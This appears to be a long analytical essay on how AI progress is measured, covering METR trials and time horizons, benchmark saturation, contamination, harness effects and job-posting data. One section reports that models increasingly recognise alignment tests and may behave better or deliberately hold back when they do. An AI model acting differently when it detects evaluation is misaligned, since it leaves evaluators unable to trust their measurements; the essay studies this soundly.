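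*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six newer models tested in the November round met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results.

In the October results, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 were also close on the index, and they were level on graded work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts their index scores at 166 and 164. A near-tie on the index therefore came with no difference in graded work in that round and a 17-point difference in the next, so no fixed conversion from index to graded work fits both.

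One possible reason is that an index combines fields in which models have different strengths. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, and Epoch's own work requires a different mix of skills. The gap could also be due to chance. If 11 tasks count equally, each is worth about nine points of the average, so two tasks on which one model met every item and the other met none would be enough to produce it. The study is therefore good evidence that two models can tie on an index without being equally useful, but only weak evidence of how large the difference usually is. It also covers only one organisation's work.

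The scoring rule matters as much as the tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI product with one made by a paid professional, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's version is at least as good. A model that met 65% of the requirements on every project but never matched the professional would score 65% under Epoch's rule and zero under this one. As models improve, a score like Epoch's tends to climb gradually, while one like the Remote Labor Index can stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply. Someone who sees only one of the two curves could easily attribute its shape to AI progress when it comes from the scoring rule.

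Brand and Burnham also note that the tasks in such tests are well defined and largely self-contained. A real job also involves finding out what the task is, so high scores would not show that AI could do a whole profession.

Graded work is fast enough to be practical, since Epoch published its two rounds within about a month of each other. It costs more as models improve, because better models need longer tasks, which take people longer to do and to judge. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of two specialists each completing 50 new 32-hour tasks, which takes 3,200 hours and easily costs more than a million dollars, not counting task design. Evaluators economise, which makes the figures less reliable. When METR (2026) expanded the tasks behind its time-horizon series, it had measured human working times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight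 hours or more, and it estimated the rest.

Indicators based on graded work also decay. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. This makes sense for a test meant to find what AI can't yet do. But if evaluators keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the average score covers only the hard ones that remain, and it can stay at 65% for years while AI takes over one job after another. A simple remedy is to keep every retired task in the total, count it as passed, and retest it occasionally.

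### METR's developer trials

A controlled trial can measure the difference AI makes to people's work, which no grading exercise can do. METR asked experienced open-source programmers to list the tasks they planned to do on their own projects, then randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers recorded how long each task took, and METR compared the two groups of tasks.

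METR collected data for its first trial between February and June 2025. The second trial began that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had also been in the first trial. A positive number in the table means tasks took longer with AI.

| Group | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
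| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Within a year, METR's estimates went from AI slowing these programmers down to AI speeding them up, but both of the later intervals include zero. METR considers the new data only very weak evidence of how large the speedup is, because AI had changed who would take part in the trial and what they would do in it.

More developers than before said they didn't want to do half their work without AI, even for pay. Of those who joined the study, 30% to 50% told METR they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty.

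Suppose, for example, that a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them. Using AI throughout cuts the total from 100 hours to 75, a saving of 25%. If the programmer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial covers only six tasks, which take 60 hours by hand and 55 with AI, so the measured saving is 8%. If the programmer withholds all five, the measured saving is zero. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the tasks that people submit, but it doesn't correct for the ones they withhold.

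Other problems arose after the draw. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers mostly gave up on slow tasks, the average time without AI came out too short, which again hides some of AI's benefit. Developers also began working on one task while an AI agent ran on another, which made it unclear which hours belonged to which task.

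METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Based on its interviews, it believes that higher expectations of AI deterred developers more than the lower pay did. That is plausible, but both changed between the two trials, so the trial can't separate their effects. Offering a random half of the recruits the old rate would have shown how much the pay cut mattered.

METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its raw results show, and its *Progress Report* (2026) calls the trial method "now unreliable". An outside re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), starts from an overall speedup of about 6% and finds a range from 5% to 25%, depending on the tasks and developers. Under assumptions that deliberately lean towards high speedups, it estimates 20% for the whole group. Selection could therefore plausibly hide a speedup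 about three times the measured one, although the 20% figure is a test of how far the estimate can move, not a best guess.

METR is considering several other designs, each with drawbacks. Giving all developers the same fixed tasks would stop them from choosing which tasks to submit, but the tasks would be less like their own work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also prevent this selection, but it would make people even more reluctant to join and require more participants to detect the same effect. Short, intensive and better-paid trials might keep more people in the study. They would still measure the speed of individual programmers, which is only one factor in AI's economic effect or in faster AI research.

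Trials also take so long that by the time one has enough data, its result applies to AI that many people no longer use. METR published its assessment of the second trial in February 2026, six months after the trial began, and programmers had adopted new tools in the meantime.

### What surveys can and can't ask

Asking people is an easier way to learn about speedups. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the results of a survey on the use of the company's models provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. To say how much AI speeds up their work, people have to estimate how long the same work would have taken without it.

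Surveys are better suited to measuring adoption than research automation, because whether someone used a chatbot last week is a much easier question to answer. A representative survey draws its respondents from the whole population by a known procedure, so it can count people who leave no trace on a given platform and whom counts of users or searches therefore miss.

Such surveys are slow and not very precise. With 1,000 respondents in each of two rounds, a rise in use from 40% to 43% could easily be chance, so a survey can't confirm small monthly movements in a trace. A survey run four times a year can support only a very simple correction to the trace.

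Survey questions also age, as Gallup's question about newspapers and radio did once people had television. Asking whether someone has "ever used AI" stops being informative when nearly everyone has. Asking whether they used it last week gets harder to answer as companies build AI into search engines and word processors, where people may use it without noticing. The questions need to name particular activities, and whenever those activities change, researchers can use Smith's remedy of overlapping the old and new wordings.

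### Investigating from inside a company

Outsiders can see little of how far AI has automated AI research, because the work happens inside a few companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to examine that work directly at one of them. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, computing and staffing figures, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

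Lorica puts the range around that estimate at 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the analysis treats the benchmarks. The low end would mean hardly any acceleration. Mowshowitz gives the confidence interval as about 1.3 to 3. The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

Mowshowitz notes that the public version of the case centres on indices of benchmark performance, so an estimate built this way can't independently check benchmark trends. "Twice the pace" is also a claim about the size of improvements, so it holds only if a point on the index means the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as lower down. Lewis disputes that assumption.

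METR may have better grounds for its estimate than it could publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Readers outside Anthropic can't recalculate the estimate, and repeating the exercise would again require the company's permission. For now, the estimate provides a single point for calibrating an outside indicator of research automation.

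## Reading benchmark trends

People usually show how fast AI is improving by plotting benchmark scores against model release dates. The slope depends on the test as well as the models, so a bend in the line doesn't by itself show that progress has sped up or slowed down.

### Saturation

Scores have to level off as they approach 100%, even if models keep improving at the same pace. The logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that analysts often use to relate ability to test scores, shows how this happens:

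score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model scores 50% when its ability equals the test's difficulty. Suppose a company releases one model a year, and each is one unit more able than the last.

| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | |
| 2 | 1 | 73% | 23 |
| 3 | 2 | 88% | 15 |
| 4 | 3 | 95% | 7 |
| 5 | 4 | 98% | 3 |

Someone who saw only the scores would think progress had nearly stopped by year five. The curve is symmetrical, so the opposite happens on a test that is too hard. The same steady progress raises the score from 2% to 5%, 12% and then 27%, which looks like a sudden acceleration.

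Chance makes scores near the top even harder to interpret. On a test of 100 tasks, the standard error of a score p is √(p(1 − p)/100), or 2.2 points at 95%. The 95% confidence interval for that score runs from about 89% to 98%, which corresponds to abilities between 2.1 and 3.8 on this curve. The test can therefore place the year-four model only within a range of 1.7 years of progress. For the year-one model, the interval runs from about 40% to 60%, which spans only 0.8 years of progress.

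A test is probably saturated when many strong models get the same score but a harder test separates them. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten releases between June and November 2026 at exactly 98.5% on the first of the organisation's ARC-AGI puzzle tests. Two of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, have the same date. On the newest test, ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 62.7% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 35%.

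Scores can saturate below 100% because some benchmarks contain faulty questions that models can get right only by luck. They can also saturate quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard maths problems. Later models can score at most two percentage points higher, however much they improve.

### Time horizons

METR gets around the percentage ceiling by expressing a model's performance in human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR calculates it in three steps:

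1. Skilled contractors attempt each task against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where there are no usable times, an expert estimates the length. This applies to 29% of the tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.
2. The model attempts each task several times, and software marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.
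3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.

The curve is the logistic one again, with the logarithm of task length as the difficulty. It simplifies to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and β equal to 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks.

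Models usually finish tasks much faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. It also doesn't mean that the model can do half of everything a professional does in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mostly self-contained software problems, and that the times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project. Lewis notes that METR's engineers were about ten times faster than the contractors on tasks that came from maintaining METR's own code.

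The average also hides large differences between tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizon, measured in hours, has no upper limit, but METR can determine a model's horizon only if it has enough tasks that the model fails. Once those tasks run out, this measure saturates too.

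### How new tasks changed the trend

The first version of the series, from March 2025, showed horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

| | First suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
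| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The models hadn't changed, but on the new tasks the older ones looked weaker and the newer ones stronger, which made the trend line steeper. A doubling time of 165 days means 21-fold growth in two years, and 131 days means 48-fold.

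Almost all of this change came from the measurement. METR also switched testing software, but three models had nearly the same horizons on the new tasks with either program (116 and 119 minutes for OpenAI's o3, for example). Random variation between runs accounted for some of the change, as did slight differences in which models the two trends cover. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones, and considers the new suite better overall.

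The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. This offers limited reassurance, because METR reused its old figures for models from before 2023 instead of re-estimating them.

The larger suite was soon too easy as well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and in May METR warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

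With so few hard tasks left, the result also depended heavily on how METR fitted the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. The original curve had to be shallow to allow for a few failures on very easy tasks. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and crossed the 50% line at a shorter task length.

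In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported results on new, harder tasks. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 110 days. This looks like an acceleration compared with January's estimate of 131 days for the period since 2023, but a slowdown compared with January's estimate of 89 days for the period since 2024.

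A fair comparison would run the same models, from the same period, on both sets of tasks. This matters because January's revision changed the doubling time since 2023 by 34 days, almost none of it due to the models, while the gap between 131 and 110 days is only 21. The November figure is good evidence that rapid growth continued beyond the limit of the old suite, but weak evidence that growth became faster.

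The human times are a less serious problem for the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the series to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. For example, if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, those tasks would look too short and growth would look too slow. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

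### Contamination

Contamination can create a false upward trend, because leaked questions have more time to spread online before developers train later models. The usual sign is a higher score on public questions than on private ones of the same kind. To reduce this risk, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports top scores only on private and "semi-private" tasks.

METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks in its January suite and asked developers not to train on them. When it left these tasks out, most models' time horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

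METR doubts that this is contamination, although it looks like it. Nearly all of the difference came from a few public tasks in which the model has to optimise a program or a machine-learning system. On four of them, the previous model's success rates ranged from 0% to 50%, and Opus 4.6's from 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on other optimisation problems.

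METR's explanation is more likely, though it relies partly on the developer's word. The public tasks contain a larger share of optimisation problems than the private ones, so the comparison mixes the effects of exposure and task type. If METR wrote a batch of new tasks and published a random half, the two halves would differ only in exposure, and a later gap between them would be much stronger evidence of contamination.

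### Training towards the test

Developers can raise a model's benchmark score without seeing the questions by training it on similar ones. *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's time-horizon series is vulnerable to this because it has few tasks in each length range, and many of the task descriptions are public. Many of the tasks that take a few hours come from cybersecurity contests, so training on such contests should lengthen a model's time horizon. The argument shows that a developer could do this, but it isn't evidence that any developer has.

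A similar effect can occur even when no one intends to game a test. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for getting the right result, which works best when software can check the answer. Benchmark designers also prefer answers that software can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures of progress sped up around 2024, when developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

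Judgement seems to lag behind. In the tests METR reported in November, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Another study in METR's *Notes* looked at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix problems in open-source software and automated tests check the result. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed.

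These results show that models do better on checkable work than on work that needs judgement, but judgement may always have been harder for them. Training towards the test would make the gap grow from one generation to the next. To detect such training, evaluators have to give each generation both kinds of task and plot the two trends side by side.

Even then, the gain may be real. If a company trains its model on thousands of coding problems, the model may become much better at coding, which will benefit customers who want code. But it would be a mistake to read its coding score as a sign of progress in law or medicine.

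### Changes in the test setup

A benchmark score also depends on the software that connects the model to the test, which evaluators call a harness. The harness determines what the model sees, which tools it can use and what it can remember from one step to the next. This can have a large effect on scores in ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of simple turn-based games. The games come without instructions, so a player has to explore to work out the rules and the goal.

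In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model played the games with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, adapted to OpenAI's system, also kept the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condensed long histories so that the model could reuse earlier work.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
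|---|---|---|
| Best models at launch, March 2026 | under 1% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

The launch figure comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's 70.3% in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

A chart that runs from under 1% in March to 100% in November combines results from two setups, a standard one and one with an adapted harness. Scores on the standard setup alone still rose by around 70 points in eight months, and the adapted harness accounts for the last 30. The adapted setup is also saturated, so it can hardly show any improvement between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, while the standard setup shows a gain of 7.6 points.

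How much extra reasoning helps also depends on the harness. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapted harness, it scored 98.0% and 98.6%. Someone who saw only the adapted-harness scores would conclude that extra reasoning hardly helps.

In the summer, OpenAI disputed its model's score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% because the official harness discarded its reasoning after each action, while Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30%. OpenAI reran the test on its own system with the reasoning retained and claimed the lead. It argued that no benchmark measures a model apart from the technology around it. ARC Prize replied that comparisons are fair only without company-specific settings.

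Each side is right about a different use of the score. A customer who will run the model on OpenAI's system learns more from the adapted setup. Someone comparing companies or following a trend needs a setup that stays the same, even if it lowers some models' scores. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. When an evaluator changes a harness, rerunning a few old models on the new one shows how much of the next jump in scores comes from the new harness.

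### Models that recognise a test

Some benchmarks test alignment rather than capability. They check whether a model acts as its developers intend, often by giving it an opportunity to cheat or cause harm. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20% of the tests, evaluators will measure misbehaviour in 8% of them. If its successor has the same tendencies but recognises 70%, the figure drops to 3%. Someone reading the trend could conclude that misbehaviour had fallen by more than half, although only the rate of test recognition had changed.

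A study by Girit, Hariharan and Shor, published in METR's *Notes* in November 2026, found that recent models are getting better at telling alignment tests from capability tests. The study used AI agents to explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Models could often tell them apart because the environment looked fake or because they detected a honeypot, a temptation that the evaluators had planted.

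A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily act differently because of it. To measure whether it does, evaluators can replace the details that give the test away with realistic ones and see whether the behaviour changes. On capability tests, recognition could bias scores in either direction, since the model might try harder or deliberately hold back. For now, a falling rate of misbehaviour on alignment tests is weaker evidence of improvement than a similar fall would have been when models were worse at spotting tests.

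### Linking tests into one index

When evaluators replace a saturated test with a harder one, the old series ends and a new one begins. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) joins such series together. Epoch AI uses this approach for its index of benchmark results, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The equation is

score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that come closest to reproducing all the known scores at once.

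The links between tests come from models with scores on more than one. Suppose α is 1 for both an old test and a new one, and model A scores 88% on the old test and 50% on the new one. Model A's capability is two units above the old test's difficulty and equal to the new test's, so the new test is two units harder. Model B has a score only on the new test, 73%, which puts its capability one unit above that test's difficulty and three above the old test's. It would have scored about 95% on the old test.

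This largely solves saturation, as long as someone keeps adding harder tests. It also lets researchers compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Ho and colleagues found that estimated capability rose roughly in a straight line over time, even though their method did not use dates.

The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. This is a fair approximation, since models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, but the mix of tests affects the result. If Epoch AI adds several hard coding benchmarks, models that are especially good at coding will rise in the index.

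It also depends on accurate linking scores. If leaked questions raised model A's old score from 73% to 88%, the new test is really only one unit harder than the old one, and model B is two units above the old test instead of three. The error affects every model whose position depends on that link. Using many linking models can average out independent errors, but not an error they share. Lewis counts about 50 benchmarks and 200 models in the index, with most models tested on fewer than half of the benchmarks.

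Another assumption is that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, only shifted or stretched. The assumed shape determines how much capability each extra point of score represents.

### Whether any scale has equal units

Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, so nobody can tell from these charts whether progress is speeding up. In the Epoch index, the size of the gap between two models depends on the curve assumed to relate capability to score. On a logistic curve, going from 88% to 95% is as big a step as going from 50% to 73%. If the relationship were a straight line, the first step would be less than a third of the second. Lewis notes that a logistic curve and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fit Epoch's data about equally well, with R² values of about 0.86 and 0.87 respectively.

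Lewis concedes that this choice makes little difference to the overall picture, and worries more that benchmark designers adapt their tests to current models. The index accelerates in mid-2024, when reasoning models were arriving. At the same time, designers introduced many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suited those models. Benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones.

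Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up in 2024, but this may not confirm the acceleration. Lewis points out that METR's suite joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones, and that the trend gets steeper at about the point where models move from the first set to the second. Both measures may therefore contain the same distortion. Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive, because a real acceleration could have produced the same data.

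The choice of units affects the shape of the horizon chart too. The horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. Minutes cannot sensibly be treated as equal units of capability, because this single update would then have added more capability than the whole previous history of AI. Plotting the logarithm of the horizon avoids this problem, but it also makes the exponential curve nearly straight. On METR's suite, every six points of score correspond to roughly one doubling of the horizon, so steady gains in score appear as exponential growth in hours.

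Nguyen and Fithian show that doublings in task length don't add equal difficulty for AI. They used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult each task was for AI. Difficulty hardly increased between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, then rose steadily for longer ones. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR estimates a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the growth between them probably came from difficulty rising so little below 30 minutes. That can't explain growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose time horizon was already above 30 minutes.

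The best reply to Lewis is that a time horizon is useful even if it isn't a scale of capability. Nguyen and Fithian say the key idea of METR's chart is its use of human time as an external yardstick. In early 2025 the best models succeeded half the time on software tasks that take people about an hour, and by November 2026 they could do the same on tasks of up to 27 hours, more than three working days. This claim about tasks can be right or wrong whether or not capability has a unit, and it helps someone who wants to know which software tasks AI will be able to do next. The Epoch index can combine many more kinds of test, but its points have no such meaning outside the index.

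Lewis accepts that people can roughly rank the gaps between models by size, and compares measuring AI capability to measuring temperature with early thermometers. Mercury and alcohol expand at slightly different rates, so thermometers using them gave different temperature scales until scientists improved their theories and instruments together. AI capability might get a proper scale in the same way, though Lewis points out that it has few fixed points comparable to freezing and boiling.

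The reply works for claims about tasks, but it doesn't justify the claim that capability in general is growing twice as fast as before. Measuring the time between models gives a comparison that doesn't depend on units. If a free model reaches in November the index score that the best paid model reached in March, it is eight months behind by that index, and rescaling the vertical axis doesn't change the gap.

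## Reading job postings

Job postings come closer than benchmarks to showing what employers do. A benchmark can show that a model is able to settle an insurance claim, but not whether any insurer lets it do so. Analysts treat a rise in postings that mention AI skills as a sign of adoption, and a fall in postings for work that AI could do as a sign of displacement, meaning that employers use AI instead of hiring people.

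The first reading relies on the share of all postings that mention AI, and the second on the number of postings in certain occupations. If a data company starts collecting 20% more advertisements of every kind, it inflates the count by 20% without changing the share. Employers inflate only the share when they start putting "AI" in advertisements for ordinary jobs.

### From vacancy to dataset

Suppose an insurer needs two claims handlers. Several things have to happen before this need turns into data, and each of them can change over time:

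1. The employer decides how to advertise. It might write one advertisement for both jobs or one for each, or fill them through referrals and advertise nothing.
2. A job board publishes the advertisement. The board's prices and its rules on how long an advertisement stays up affect how many it carries.
3. A scraper, which is a program that copies web pages, collects the advertisement. It can lose a whole job board overnight if the board redesigns its site or blocks scrapers.
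4. The data company removes duplicates. If the insurer uses its own website and three boards, the scraper finds four copies. Software easily merges identical copies, but it may count one twice if a recruitment agency has reworded it. AI tools make rewording almost effortless.
5. A keyword list or a trained model assigns an occupation and a set of skills. The company can revise either at any time.

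In the product formula for trace counts, the employer's choices affect the number of acts, and the later steps mostly affect the share of acts recorded.

Payroll records avoid the first four steps but not the fifth. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) study employment using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. Job titles were missing for roughly 30% of their sample. For the latest version, they filled in the titles they could from each worker's other records and improved the matching of occupations to AI ratings. The broad results held, but the estimates that adjust for events at each firm were more sensitive to these changes.

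### When the vocabulary spreads

A job posting can mention AI even if the job doesn't involve it. The employer may describe itself as "AI-driven", warn applicants that software will screen them, or ask them not to write their cover letters with a chatbot. In the table, an analyst counts every posting that mentions AI, while the amount of AI work on offer stays the same.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
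| All postings | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Postings for AI work | 300 | 300 |
| Postings for AI work that mention AI | 240 | 240 |
| Other postings that mention AI | 160 | 560 |
| All postings that mention AI | 400 | 800 |
| AI share | 4% | 8% |

The AI share doubles because employers added a phrase about AI to 400 of the 9,700 ordinary advertisements, about one in 24. A chart of the share would look the same if the amount of AI work had doubled.

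An analyst can tell the two apart by reading a sample by hand. If the analyst draws 200 matching advertisements at random from each year, about 120 from the first year and 60 from the second should be for AI work. Multiplying each year's share by the fraction that is genuine gives 4% × 0.6 = 2.4% in the first year and 8% × 0.3 = 2.4% in the second, so the apparent growth disappears. Because the sample is small, the second year's fraction has a margin of error of about six percentage points, and that year's corrected share could be anywhere from 1.9% to 2.9%. This range is narrow enough to rule out a doubling but too wide to detect a real rise of a tenth.

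Sampling the matches also can't find the 60 postings for AI work that never mention AI. They are scattered among 9,600 others, so reading 200 of those would turn up about one. The number of missed postings may grow. Few advertisements for office jobs ask for email skills, and employers may likewise stop mentioning AI once they take its use for granted, much as the Gezi Park protesters dropped their hashtags when everyone knew the topic. The measured AI share could then fall while adoption rises.

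Revised skill lists cause a different error. A list from 2022 might include "machine learning" but can't include the names of tools that came out later. If the data company adds those names and tags only new postings with them, the series jumps on the date of the revision. If it also re-tags the old postings, the jump disappears but the published history changes, and an analyst who didn't save the earlier version can't tell by how much. Smith's remedy for ageing survey questions, overlapping the old and new versions, also works here if the data company supplies the text of the advertisements as well as the tags.

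Some researchers use job postings to decide which firms have adopted AI. AI World summarises one such study, by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025), which covers 62 million workers at 285,000 firms. The study counts a firm as an adopter if it has advertised for an "AI integrator". Junior hiring slowed sharply at the adopting firms from the first quarter of 2023, while senior employment kept growing.

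A firm that bought chatbot subscriptions for its whole staff without advertising for an integrator would count as a non-adopter here. If such mistakes were random, they would make the measured difference between the two groups smaller than the true effect. But firms that advertise for integrators probably differ in other ways, such as how fast they hired during the pandemic. The timing is also suspicious, since ChatGPT had been public for only one to four months and few firms could have reorganised junior work around it that quickly. Firms might have held back on hiring because they expected AI to take over the work later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list anticipation, poor measurement and the choice to adopt among the difficulties with such comparisons.

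### Postings without hires

To read a fall in postings as a fall in hiring, an analyst has to assume that the number of hires per posting stays the same:

hires = postings × hires per posting

If 1,000 postings led to 800 hires last year and another 1,000 led to 640 this year, hiring has fallen by a fifth while the number of postings has stayed the same.

Employers have always posted some jobs that they didn't mean to fill. They may want to keep candidates on file, or need to advertise a job they have already promised to someone. Generative AI probably makes this more common, because the effort of writing an advertisement used to put off employers who weren't serious. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, citing Wiles and Horton (2025), say that AI can lead employers to post more jobs that they have less intention of filling. They give such problems as a reason to prefer payroll data. The extra postings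 would hide displacement by keeping the number of postings up while hiring fell.

AI-written applications could push the count the other way. Many datasets report how many advertisements are open at a given moment, which depends on how long each one stays up:

open postings = new postings per week × weeks each stays open

If employers post 100 jobs a week and each posting stays open for four weeks, 400 are open at any time. Suppose applicants now use AI to send dozens of applications each, and employers close their postings after two weeks because they have more applications than they can read. Only 200 postings are then open, so demand for workers appears to have halved, although employers are advertising and filling as many jobs as before. Counting new postings instead of open ones avoids this error, but it doesn't help if overwhelmed employers stop advertising and turn to referrals.

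The usual safeguard is to compare occupations that are highly exposed to AI, meaning AI could do or help with many of their tasks, with occupations that are not. This removes changes that affect both groups equally. But AI writing tools probably spread first among people who apply for office jobs and the employers who offer them, so hires per posting may change most in the highly exposed occupations. A change in recruitment would then look like a change in demand for workers.

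### France: postings and hires

PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) takes its data on French postings from Lightcast, a company that collects online job advertisements. Between 2024 and 2025, postings in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16%, from about 5.7 million to 4.8 million. Postings also fell in the other three quarters, including drops of about 18% (from 4.0 to 3.3 million) and 13% (from 3.0 to 2.6 million) in two of them. Exposure to AI therefore made little visible difference, though the fall in the most exposed occupations would look like displacement if read on its own.

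Hiring records show a difference between occupations that the postings don't. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that young people's permanent hires have fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations where generative AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. The two sources of data can both be right, because they cover different periods and an advertisement doesn't record the age of the person hired, so a fall among young people can fail to show up in a count for all ages.

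Hiring can fall by 75,000 without 75,000 jobs disappearing. Bergeaud and colleagues also found that fewer contracts were ending, and that total employment at firms reporting intensive AI use did not differ significantly from that at other firms. When people stay in their jobs, employers have fewer to refill. A firm of 100 people that loses 20 a year has to hire 20 to stay the same size. If only 12 leave, it hires 12, so its hiring and probably its job advertising fall by 40% while it still employs 100 people. Young people are hurt most, because they are the ones trying to enter the job market.

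### The payroll gap in the United States

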